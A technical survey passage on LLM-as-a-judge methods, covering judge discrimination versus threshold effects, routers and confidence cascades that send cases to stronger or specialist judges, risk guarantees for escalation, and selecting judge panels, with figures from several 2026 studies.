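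The test depends only on which version scores higher, so a misplaced threshold can't explain these failures. The differences between classes must come from how well the judge tells better versions from worse ones, which depends partly on how finely it uses its scale. Leniency can still cause failures if the judge gives nearly everything full marks, because a better version then has no room to score higher.

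### Judging step by step

*Time to REFLECT* also tested whether judges do better when they score smaller units. In the step-by-step version, the judge reads the question, the trace so far and one candidate next step, and scores only that step. For reports, it scores one passage at a time. The paper tested four judges this way on reasoning faults and report faults, with and without a rubric that splits the score into separate qualities. Success rates rose in all 16 comparisons.

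| Judge and material | Whole | In parts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning, no rubric | 0.0% | 34.3% | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning, no rubric | 22.9% | 56.4% | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning, rubric | 37.1% | 55.7% | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4, reports, rubric | 38.0% | 55.3% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reports, no rubric | 32.0% | 34.8% | 2.8 |

Part of the gain comes from giving the judge the altered step to score, so it doesn't have to find that step among dozens of others. In deployment nobody knows which step is faulty, so the judge would have to score all of them, which would take more compute and create more chances for a false alarm.

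Smaller units also do not suit every fault. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they worked best for faults visible in one place, such as a repeated search, missing evidence or clumsy language. Scoring the work as a whole was better for shallow reflection, where an agent summarises its results without noticing what is missing, and for drift away from the user's question. In both cases, a single step can look sensible, and the fault is visible only when that step is compared with the rest of the work.

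The rubric's value also depended on the material. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged reports passage by passage, a rubric raised its success rate from 23.2% to 56.9%. When it judged reasoning step by step, the rate was 55.7% without a rubric and 55.4% with one. These results support the idea that error classes call for different prompts and different ways of presenting the evidence. A single model could still cover all the classes by judging the same trace twice, once in steps and once as a whole.

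### Strict and lenient judges

Other studies come closer to the question of thresholds because they record which mistakes judges make. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judges, made by combining six judging methods with five models. The judges assessed 931 attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on Android phones, such as creating a folder or finding a car park. People labelled 492 of the attempts as successes and 439 as failures. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

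In cases where at least four of five existing methods were wrong, the most common type of error differed by model. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such cases, and 30 of them were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 of them were failures that the judges accepted. The GPT-based judges often relied only on the final screen. For example, when an agent created the right folder and then moved elsewhere, they marked the task as failed. The Qwen-based judges tended to overlook conditions or accept half-finished work. When the task was to find the nearest car park, they accepted any car park.

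GPT-5-mini's strictness here may not hold in general, because these are only the hardest cases and strictness also depends on the judging method. The next table covers all 931 attempts under two methods. One shows the judge the last screen and a description of its contents, while the other shows every screen and gives fuller instructions. The error rates and d', the measure of discrimination, are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

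| Model and material shown | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, last screen | 7.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, last screen | 20.1% | 17.1% | 81.5% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, every screen | 14.9% | 4.5% | 90.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, every screen | 40.2% | 1.8% | 80.1% | 2.3 |

When shown only the last screen, the two models discriminate equally well, but GPT-5-mini is less accurate because its threshold for accepting an attempt is too high. When shown every screen, Qwen discriminates better, but its accuracy falls slightly because it accepts far too many attempts. With the same discrimination and a threshold midway between the two groups, its accuracy would be about 88%. These estimates are approximate because d' assumes that the two groups have equal width, but they show that a single accuracy figure can hide an improvement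 in discrimination.

Wang and colleagues also changed the threshold in one of their methods, which breaks a task into necessary sub-goals and normally accepts an attempt only if the agent achieved all of them. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, lowering the requirement to 80% of the sub-goals raised accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%. The judge recognised 77.4% of the successes, up from 63.8%, but a smaller share of its acceptances were right. Almost a fifth of its verdicts were still wrong, even with a cutoff tried out on the same cases, so most of its errors come from poor discrimination between successes and failures.

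The judges' stated confidence was no help in setting a threshold, because it was "high" on a scale of high, medium and low for 95 to 100% of their verdicts. Counting how many of the six methods accepted an attempt worked much better. With GPT-5-mini, requiring three votes gave a precision of 90.0% and recognised 93.3% of the successes. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but recognised only 67.4% of the successes.

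Whether a judge tends to accept failures or reject successes may matter when developers use its verdicts to train agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both 88.8% accurate on one set of phone tasks, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures. At its best point in training, an agent rewarded by GPT-5.2 completed 42.6% of the easy tasks, compared with 39.9% for one rewarded by Qwen. This evidence is weak because the two agents were level on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

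### Accepting wrong answers

Strong judges can also err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. In 60 to 65% of their errors, the top three judges accepted a wrong answer.

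That share can correspond to different error rates, depending on how many of the solutions were wrong. Suppose a judge makes 10 errors on 100 solutions, accepting six wrong ones and rejecting four right ones. If 50 of the solutions are wrong, it accepts 12% of the wrong ones and rejects 8% of the right ones. If only 20 are wrong, it accepts 30% and rejects 5%. In either case, these rates aren't enough to determine whether the judge needs a higher threshold for accepting solutions or needs to get better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

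The labels may also exaggerate the tendency. A program labeled each solution right or wrong, and labeled it wrong if it could not find a final answer in the text. If such a solution was in fact correct, a judge that accepted it would be counted as accepting a wrong one.

Label errors might also explain part of an apparent difference between subjects. Phi-4 scored 98.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 79.5% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Laddha and colleagues attribute this gap to the common sense that HellaSwag requires. But the judges were shown the correct option, and the strong ones all had nearly the same score. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored between 79.4% and 79.5% with one-word verdicts, and two larger-budget reasoning versions of Phi-4 reached 79.7%. Models that differ this much would be more likely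 to score the same if many of the labels were wrong.

Comparisons on one dataset are safer because the labels stay the same. Letting Qwen3-4B reason at length before its verdict raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 91.3% to 79.5% on competition mathematics. Laddha and colleagues found that long reasoning helped 8 of 13 judges on general questions and hurt 8 of 13 on mathematics. Developers know the subject before calling the judge, so they could set a separate reasoning budget for each subject.

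Instructions to be lenient or strict changed the accuracy of weak judges much more than that of strong ones. A lenient prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, because the model accepted wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Across six such personas, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points when it gave one-word verdicts. Rewording the prompt is unlikely to correct any tendency these strong judges have to accept wrong solutions.

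### What examples in the prompt change

Data from *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), a human rights study, can show whether examples improve a judge's discrimination or only move its threshold. The study put 1,124 questions to four chatbots, and experts labelled the replies according to whether they agreed with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four models then judged the replies, first with detailed instructions alone and then with four labelled examples added. The table shows the results, excluding replies that the experts considered only partly aligned. The d' values come from the published confusion matrices.

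| Judge | Violations flagged | Sound replies flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% → 88.3% | 11.2% → 9.5% | 2.5 → 2.5 |
| Grok-4-1-fast | 79.1% → 76.5% | 6.8% → 6.0% | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 82.0% → 81.2% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 25.7% → 45.2% | 0.9% → 2.7% | 1.7 → 1.8 |

Of the four judges, Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, changed the most when given examples. It flagged many more violations, but also three times as large a share of the sound replies, and its discrimination barely changed. This supports Raad and colleagues' suggestion that examples mainly shift a judge's threshold. With a threshold midway between sound replies and violations, Fanar would have flagged about 80% of the violations without any examples, but also about 20% of the sound replies. Its discrimination would still be the weakest of the four. Fanar's figures exclude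 many cases that its safety filter blocked, and these were disproportionately violations.

The partly aligned replies show the judges' thresholds more directly. The judges had to call each of these 711 replies aligned or misaligned, although neither label was right. Raad and colleagues subtracted the percentage called misaligned from the percentage called aligned. When the judges had the same instructions, the difference was −24.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, −10.0 for Gemini, +5.8 for Grok and +81.6 for Fanar. Adding examples narrowed the range to between −17.9 and +52.2 but left the judges in the same order. A developer who swaps one judge for another can therefore change the verdict on many borderline cases, even if both judges are equally accurate on clear ones.

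### Clear and ambiguous answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judges. Each judge marked 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answer supplied, and average accuracy was 96.5%. They define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models. Reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

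An average judge made about 21 errors, so a change of 28.9 points in leniency amounts to about six of them. Detailed prompts seem to have replaced some wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, as a stricter threshold would. Leniency would also have fallen if the prompts had removed wrong acceptances without adding wrong rejections, but accuracy would then have risen, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that design choices rarely affected accuracy.

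The errors were concentrated in a few ambiguous answers. All 60 judges agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. In both groups, the majority's verdict became the correct label. The researchers labeled the remaining 47 by hand. The 124 answers can therefore account for at most about 12 of an average judge's 21 errors, so the 47 ambiguous answers, 8% of the total, must account for at least 40% of the errors. Design choices also made more difference on the ambiguous answers than on clear ones.

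This labelling method hides any mistake that nearly all the judges share, because a wrong answer they all accepted would count as right. The study is therefore better evidence of how judges differ than of how often they are wrong.

### What a curve for each class would add

Most of these experiments report one operating point, which is the judge's error rates at a single threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of faulty cases flagged against the share of sound cases flagged at every threshold.

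With a separate curve for each error class, a developer could see which problem a judge has. Suppose a judge misses many invented citations but few wrong tool choices. If the two curves coincide, the judge separates good from bad equally well in both classes, and a lower threshold for citations would remove the difference. If the citation curve lies below the other, no threshold will make the judge separate good from bad as well for citations as for tool choices. If two judges' curves cross for one class, the better choice depends on how serious false alarms are in that class.

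Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring how judges' error rates differ by type of failure. They report an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 to 0.88 for their sub-goal score and 0.92 to 0.96 for the vote count. This area is the probability that a judge ranks a random faulty case as worse than a random sound one, counting ties as half. But they pooled all failures, so the judges could do poorly on one class even where the overall figure is high.

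The success rate in *Time to REFLECT* is similar to the area under the curve, except that ties count as zero and each faulty case is compared only with its own original. Since the judges scored both versions of every pair, the same scores could be used to draw a curve for each class and show how many of the judges' failures were ties. The curves would be rough, however, because estimating a detection rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 faulty cases, and the largest group in the table of planted faults has 83.

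## How routing functions assign cases, and what a wrong route costs

In *Time to REFLECT*, different judges did poorly on different kinds of fault. A developer could send each case to the judge best suited to it, but would need a router (a rule or model that picks the judge). The router bases its choice on a routing signal, which is whatever information about the case is available before the chosen judge runs.

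### Kinds of router

| Router | Routing signal | How a developer fits it | When it is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A field in the request, such as the criterion to check | By hand | The field names the error class |
| Metadata | The dataset, product or customer behind the case | By comparing judges on an audit set for each source | Sources differ in the faults they contain |
| Separate classifier | The text of the case | By training on cases labelled with the right class or the right judge | The text reveals the class |
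| Learned gate | The text of the case | By training it together with the specialists | The developer can train the specialists |
| Learning to defer | The text of the case | By training on cases with both the true verdict and the second judge's | The second judge stays the same |
| Confidence | The first judge's score | By choosing a cutoff on an audit set | Wrong verdicts have lower scores than right ones |

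A fixed rule cannot misroute a case if the field it reads is correct. Metadata, which Zhu and colleagues use to select judges, is a weaker signal because it shows only which judge does best on average in a slice.

A separate classifier has to infer the best judge from the text. *RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested such classifiers on models that answer questions rather than judge. The router receives an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that represents its text, and predicts which model in a pool will answer correctly. With three models to choose from, the best of five trained routers scored between 97% and 109% of the best single model's score, depending on the benchmark. A perfect router would have scored between 108% and 142% of it.

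The perfect router is a misleading target, though. Huang and colleagues assembled ten weak models that each scored at most 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, and a perfect router over them would score 95%. But if ten models guessed at random, at least one would be right 94% of the time, and no router could predict from the question which one. The odds are the same for four judges tossing coins over a two-way verdict.

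Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced the learned gate in 1991 as part of a design called a mixture of experts. A gating network takes the case as input and gives each expert a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training adjusts the gate and the experts together, so an expert that does better than the others on a case gets more weight on similar cases and learns more from them. The developer doesn't have to label the classes, but the learned division may not match the error classes the developer cares about. The method also requires access to the experts' parameters, which rules out prompted commercial models.

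In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, a model either gives a verdict or passes the case to an expert, usually a person in the original work. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 how to train such a model by treating "defer" as one more label, which counts as correct whenever the expert was right. The best rule is to defer when the expert is more likely than the model to be right on the case. A judge that is 60% sure should keep a case if the second judge would be right 55% of the time. A judge that is 85% sure should defer if the second judge would be right 98% of the time. A rule that defers whenever the first judge is less than 70% sure would pass on the first case and keep the second.

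### The break-even point

The accuracy of a routed system is a sum over every combination of class and judge:

accuracy = Σₖ Σⱼ P(class k) × P(route j | class k) × a(j, k)

Here a(j, k) is the accuracy of judge j on the cases of class k that reach it. Suppose each specialist is right on 95% of the cases in its own class and 40% of the others, and the router picks the right specialist with probability r in every class. The accuracy is then 0.95r + 0.40(1 − r). To match a general judge that is right 80% of the time, the router needs

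r = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.73.

Specialists that beat the general judge by 15 points on their own classes still do worse overall if more than about 27% of cases go to the wrong specialist. That threshold depends heavily on how badly a specialist does outside its class.

| Specialist on its own class | Specialist on other classes | Routing accuracy needed to match 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 40% |
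| 95% | 40% | 73% |
| 95% | 0% | 84% |
| 85% | 70% | 67% |
| 85% | 40% | 89% |

A developer should measure a(j, k) on cases the router sent, not on a random sample of the class. Misrouted cases are often ambiguous, so a specialist will probably do worse on them than on typical cases from the same class. For the same reason, it may do better than its average on correctly routed cases. The formula also counts every mistake equally. If a false accusation is worse than a missed fault, the developer should replace each accuracy with an expected loss.

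### When the class is the answer

The break-even calculation assumes that a router can identify each case's class. For citations, the class is the verdict itself, so a router that always succeeded would make the specialists unnecessary. Any citation checker that routes cases to specialists has to deal with this circularity.

The counts for GPT-5.5 given earlier show how much wrong routes matter. Suppose GPT-5.5's verdict determines which specialist judges each case, and the specialists have the same 95% and 40% accuracies as before.

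| True class | GPT-5.5's own verdict is right | Specialist's verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Uncertain | 28.8% | 55.8% |
| Fabricated | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| All | 87.9% | 88.4% |

The second call raises overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, because the specialists correct a wrong verdict from the router in 4.8% of all cases and overturn a correct one in 4.4%. The improvement on uncertain citations depends entirely on the assumption that specialists recognise 40% of the cases that don't belong to them. If they recognised none, overall accuracy would be 83.5%, and the developer would do better to use the router's verdict alone.

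One way to avoid the circularity is to route cases by their pattern of evidence. A program can search for the citation and record whether every field matches a source, one field conflicts with a source, or no source exists. This pattern is available before any judge runs, but it doesn't determine the verdict, since a conflicting page number may be fabricated or may reflect a database error. Each specialist must therefore be able to return any verdict, and is worth using if it outperforms the general judge on cases with its pattern. This method requires a search for every case, including the easy ones. If the search misses an existing paper, it also sends a real citation to the specialist for missing records.

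Another way to limit the harm from misrouting is to let specialists hand cases back to a general judge. Suppose they hand back half of the misrouted cases and 5% of the correctly routed ones, and the general judge is right on 80% of the cases it gets back. The routing accuracy needed to break even then falls from 73% to 58%, with an average of about 1.2 calls per case. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the returned cases are likely to be harder than average for the general judge too.

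Sending each case to two specialists takes more calls. Suppose the right specialist is one of the two in 90% of cases, the specialists' errors are independent, and when they disagree and one is right, a third judge picks the right answer 80% of the time. The system would then be right about 82% of the time and need about 2.6 calls per case, while the general judge is right 80% of the time with one call.

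### Confidence cascades

A confidence cascade avoids the circularity because it works without identifying the error class. A judge that needs little compute gives the first verdict, which stands if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a stronger judge decides. A needless escalation adds one call, while a missed one leaves the first judge's error in place. Neither mistake sends a case to a judge built for a different error class. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* applies this design to training, with a reward model (a fast model trained to score answers by human preference) as the first judge.

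Two studies from autumn 2026 tested cascades that start with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sent Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much per judgment and has a median response time of 1.89 seconds, compared with 0.15 for Jev. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 as the second judge and also tried pplx-decider and the small open model Kev-4B as first judges.

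The judges had to pick the best of several answers, usually two. LLMBar tests whether an answer follows instructions. In JudgeBench, the judge must pick the correct one of two answers in mathematics, coding, reasoning or expert knowledge. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and its successor, RewardBench 2, has four answers to choose from. Both studies set their thresholds on separate data before testing. Cost in the table is relative to using the second judge for every case.

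| Benchmark | First and second judge | First alone | Cascade | Second alone | Escalated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Jev, Opus 5.5 | 87.5% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 10% | 15% |
| LLMBar | pplx-decider, Opus 5.5 | 90.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 17% | 21% |
| LLMBar | Kev-4B, Opus 5.5 | 78.2% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 80% | 83% |
| JudgeBench | Jev, Opus 5.5 | 81.5% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 60% | 62% |
| JudgeBench | pplx-decider, Opus 5.5 | 81.5% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 41% | 43% |
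| JudgeBench | Kev-4B, Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 67% | 70% |
| JudgeBench | Jev, GPT-6 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| RewardBench | Jev, GPT-6 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| RewardBench 2 | Jev, Opus 5.5 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 0% | 2% |

On LLMBar, the cascade from Jev to Opus retained 99% of Opus's accuracy for 15% of its cost. The one-point difference is about three pairs. On JudgeBench, the same cascade retained 98% but saved only 38% of the cost, because Jev's confidence was low far more often. On RewardBench, the cascade was more accurate than GPT-6 alone, because the two judges err on different pairs and Jev's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

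Part of any cascade's improvement comes from using a better judge on some cases, so Subramanian compared each cascade with one that escalates the same share of cases at random. With Jev as the first judge, random escalation would give 88.0% on LLMBar and 89.2% on JudgeBench. Escalating by confidence adds about three points over random escalation on each benchmark. Most of the rise from 81.5% on JudgeBench comes from letting Opus judge 60% of the pairs.

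Subramanian fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to seven signals from Kev-4B, but it predicted that model's errors on unseen cases no more accurately than raw confidence did. As a router, it reached 91.5% on JudgeBench, compared with 88.7% for raw confidence in the same test, but only by escalating 84% of pairs instead of 69%.

A fixed rule can perform nearly as well as a cascade when the developer knows the kind of task. Based on figures from Li, Miao and colleagues, sending every RewardBench pair to Jev and every JudgeBench pair to GPT-6 would have been 92.8% accurate over their 1,610 test pairs, at about 37% of the cost of GPT-6 alone. Their cascade scored 93.4% at 41% of GPT-6's cost, and GPT-6 alone scored 92.5%. The fixed rule uses hindsight about which benchmark is hard for Jev, but developers often have similar knowledge about their own tasks.

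### Which errors confidence reveals

The area under the ROC curve can also show how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for routing. Li, Miao and colleagues measured 0.88 for Jev on RewardBench, 0.83 on a test of whether supplied evidence supports an answer, and 0.73 on JudgeBench. Across these three tasks, Jev was right in 55% of cases when its confidence was below 0.6 and in 98% when it was 1. Subramanian found 0.71 to 0.88 for a later version of Jev on five benchmarks, and 0.63 to 0.81 for Kev-4B.

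Jev does well when it can read the verdict off the text and badly when it has to work something out. It scored within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, refusals of harmful requests and claims checked against supplied evidence, but trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. On code, both judges scored at least 99% where the bug was visible in the text, but Jev was 21 points behind on problems that require tracing what the program does. Faulty labels don't explain the gap. A member of the team reviewed the 69 disputed JudgeBench pairs without seeing the labels or the judges' answers, and agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and Jev on one.

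These weaknesses do limited damage in a cascade because Jev usually has low confidence when it is wrong. In the JudgeBench test with GPT-6, the escalated pairs contained 90% of Jev's errors. Confident errors are more dangerous, and they were more common when the worse answer was more elaborately written. On those pairs, 7.9% of Jev's verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 would let the cascade match GPT-6 on pairs where the worse answer is more elaborate, but it would escalate 76% of them.

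For long answers judged without a reference, the area under the curve was 0.498, so no threshold would help. Escalation would not have helped much either, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on only 56% of these answers, despite an average confidence of 0.96.

A cascade also cannot fix an error that both judges make. GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that Jev got wrong, so no threshold could fix the other 15. The overlap can be much larger. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that three low-priced LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, and a cascade built from them barely beat the best single judge.

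Giving a judge better evidence sometimes helps about as much as using a better judge. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer per question and asked Jev whether each response agreed with it. Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, close to what escalation to Opus achieved. On RewardBench 2, reference answers lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%, because many of those questions have no single correct answer to check against. A router could therefore choose the evidence as well as the judge, and supply a reference answer only when a question has one correct answer.

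*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) routes cases by whether the judge lacks evidence. When the judge's confidence is low, it tries again with retrieved documents, and the system withholds the verdict if the risk of error is still too high. With the permitted risk set at 20%, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of the evaluations on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, without retrieval, and the smaller Qwen3-4B settled 9%. Retrieval let the judges settle many more cases, though it did not always increase their confidence.

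### Setting the escalation threshold

The right threshold depends on the task. A cascade starting with Jev came within half a point of GPT-6 without escalating any pairs on RewardBench, but had to escalate 90% of them to do so on JudgeBench. Li, Miao and colleagues chose one threshold for both benchmarks using 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. They took the cheapest threshold whose accuracy on those pairs was at most two points below that of the second judge alone. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, this rule selected 0.7, which gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark.

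A stricter rule requires the loss to stay within two points even on a pessimistic estimate, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. In simulations with about 100 labels, the original rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points in 40 to 50% of draws, and the stricter rule did so in about 5%. Using separate thresholds for the two benchmarks reduced that rate to 0.6%. Li, Miao and colleagues then ran the stricter rule live on two new sets of correctness questions, with 100 labels and a separate threshold for each. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy on both, at 88.2% and 94.7%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs overall and saved only a quarter of the cost.

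Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, provide a formal guarantee. The user chooses a tolerated disagreement rate α and a failure probability δ, and the method finds a confidence threshold λ such that

P(verdict agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. To find λ, the method starts from a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the majority of human annotators on an audit set, and computes an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops at the last threshold before the bound exceeds α. If α and δ are both 10% and the judge accepts 100 audit cases at some threshold, it may disagree with people on at most five of them. Six disagreements would be too many, although 6% is well below the 10% limit, because the true rate could still be above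 10%.

The same procedure sets a threshold for every judge in a cascade. A case gets no verdict if even the last judge's confidence falls below its threshold, so the guarantee covers only the cases that get one. Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models, on a set of real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement. The cascade judged 63% of the pairs, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the chosen δ of 10%. Setting GPT-4's threshold by its observed agreement rate, without the confidence bound, met the target in only 54%.

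Coverage depends largely on a good measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times with different examples of human preferences and averaged the probabilities. This made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With a single prompt per judge, the cascade cost 66% as much as GPT-4 and still judged 61% of the pairs. *SCOPE*, a later method with a similar user-set error limit, instead measures confidence by judging each pair in both orders.

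The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the audit set. Its guarantee held in a test where the audit set and the new cases contained answers from different chatbots, but a new kind of error could still break it. The guarantee also concerns agreement with human annotators, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that most of them share.

For a judge with several error classes, the guarantee's main limitation is that it averages over all accepted cases. If 900 accepted cases belong to class A and have 95% agreement, while 100 belong to class B and have 45%, the overall rate is 90%. A developer who can identify the classes in advance can run the procedure on each slice separately. With α and δ at 10%, each slice needs at least 22 accepted audit cases, even if the judge makes no mistakes on them.

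If the class is what the judge has to determine, the developer can instead run the procedure separately for each verdict the judge returns. This limits how often a "fabricated" verdict is wrong, but not how many fabricated citations the judge passes as real.

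## Experiments comparing specialists, panels and single judges

A developer with several judges can use only the best one, combine the verdicts of all of them, or use different judges for different cases. Zhu and colleagues compared these options on safety, preference, code, mathematics and summary tasks. Most of their judges were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and one was the larger DeepSeek V4 Flash.

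### The value of one more judge

Even an accurate judge adds nothing to a panel that already gives the same verdicts. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure a judge's value given the judges already in use. For every combination of verdicts that a panel S can return, they estimate the share of cases that are truly faulty and use it as the prediction. The panel's risk R(S) is the average squared gap between the prediction and the truth, which is 1 for a faulty case and 0 for a sound one. The conditional gain from adding judge j is

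g(j | S) = R(S) − R(S ∪ {j}).

Suppose one judge flags 100 cases, of which 70 are faulty. The prediction is 0.7 for all of them, and the risk is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A second judge flags 60 of these cases, of which 54 are faulty, and passes the other 40, of which 16 are faulty. The predictions become 0.9 for the flagged cases and 0.4 for the passed ones. The risk falls to 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15, a gain of 0.06. If the second judge had flagged all 100, its gain on these cases would have been zero.

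With the true shares, adding a judge never increases the risk. Zhu and colleagues prove that the reduction in risk equals the average squared change in the prediction, whether or not the judges err independently. But a developer has to estimate the shares from a limited audit set, and each new judge divides the cases into smaller groups, so an extra judge can raise the risk.

The gain determines a judge's role. A copy adds too little to be worth calling, a complement adds enough across all cases, and a specialist adds enough on one slice. A judge can be both a complement and a specialist, and its role can change when another judge joins the panel. "Specialist" here covers more than judges whose prompt or training targets one error class. Most of these specialists are general models that happen to help on one slice, where they join the common panel instead of replacing it.

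To build a panel, Zhu and colleagues estimate the shares on one part of the audit set and measure gains on another. They start with no judges and repeatedly add the one with the largest gain, less any penalty for cost, until no remaining judge's gain exceeds a threshold, normally 0.005. Then they run the same search within each slice, keeping the common panel fixed, and test the finished plan on a third part of the data. Because the search adds one judge at a time, it can miss a pair of judges that help only when used together. This happened in 3 of 10 random splits of JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, and in none of the LLMBar splits.

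The router cannot use true labels to route cases. If finding a case's slice takes another model call, the developer has to include that call in the cost.

### Where extra judges helped

The table shows results averaged over ten random splits. "All judges" predicts from the full combination of verdicts, while "all judges, best method" is the best of several regressions that weight each verdict. Always predicting 50% on a yes-or-no task would give a risk of 0.25.

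| Benchmark | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Calls per case | Risk, selected judges | Risk, all judges, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K reasoning | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 | 0.214 | 0.196 |
| MBPP | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.7 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| JailbreakBench | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| LLMBar | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 | 0.188 | 0.180 |
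| RewardBench | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.8 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Arena100K | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 | 0.232 | 0.229 |
| SummEval | – | – | – | 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 | 0.068 | 0.054 |

On Arena100K, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, and SummEval, which has human ratings of summaries, the search stopped after one judge. Calling all seven would have lowered the risk by less than 0.004 even with the best method. Calling every judge helped more on RewardBench and MATH-500, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it cut the risk by 31% and 21% respectively compared with the selected panel. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the search stopped after choosing the program that runs each solution's tests, because the tests settled every case.

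Selecting judges raised accuracy most on LLMBar, by 6.4 points over using all seven judges and 5.1 over the best single judge. But the 66.9% accuracy for all seven is a weak baseline, because seven two-way verdicts can form 128 combinations and the 418 labelled cases provided only about three per combination. The best regression used the same seven verdicts and had a lower risk than the selected panel. Across ten comparisons, including three versions of LLMBar with different lead judges, calling every judge and combining the verdicts with the best method gave a lower risk than the selected panel in nine and tied in the tenth. Selecting judges therefore saved calls but did not predict better than a good combination of all the verdicts.

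Routing also explains little of the gain on LLMBar. When Zhu and colleagues raised the stopping threshold from 0.005 to 0.02, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.4% and the number of calls fell from 3.5 to exactly 2.0. At the lower threshold, the search had chosen DeepSeek and Prometheus, a model trained for judging, as common judges in all ten splits. At the higher threshold, the plan most likely consisted of that pair and no specialists. If so, the pair alone did slightly better than the same pair with specialists added.

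The slices on LLMBar are also easier to identify than those in most deployments. The benchmark includes labels for whether each pair of answers is natural or adversarial, and for how the adversarial pairs were produced. Zhu and colleagues count these labels as metadata, which is correct within the benchmark, but a developer checking live answers would have to infer them, with some errors.

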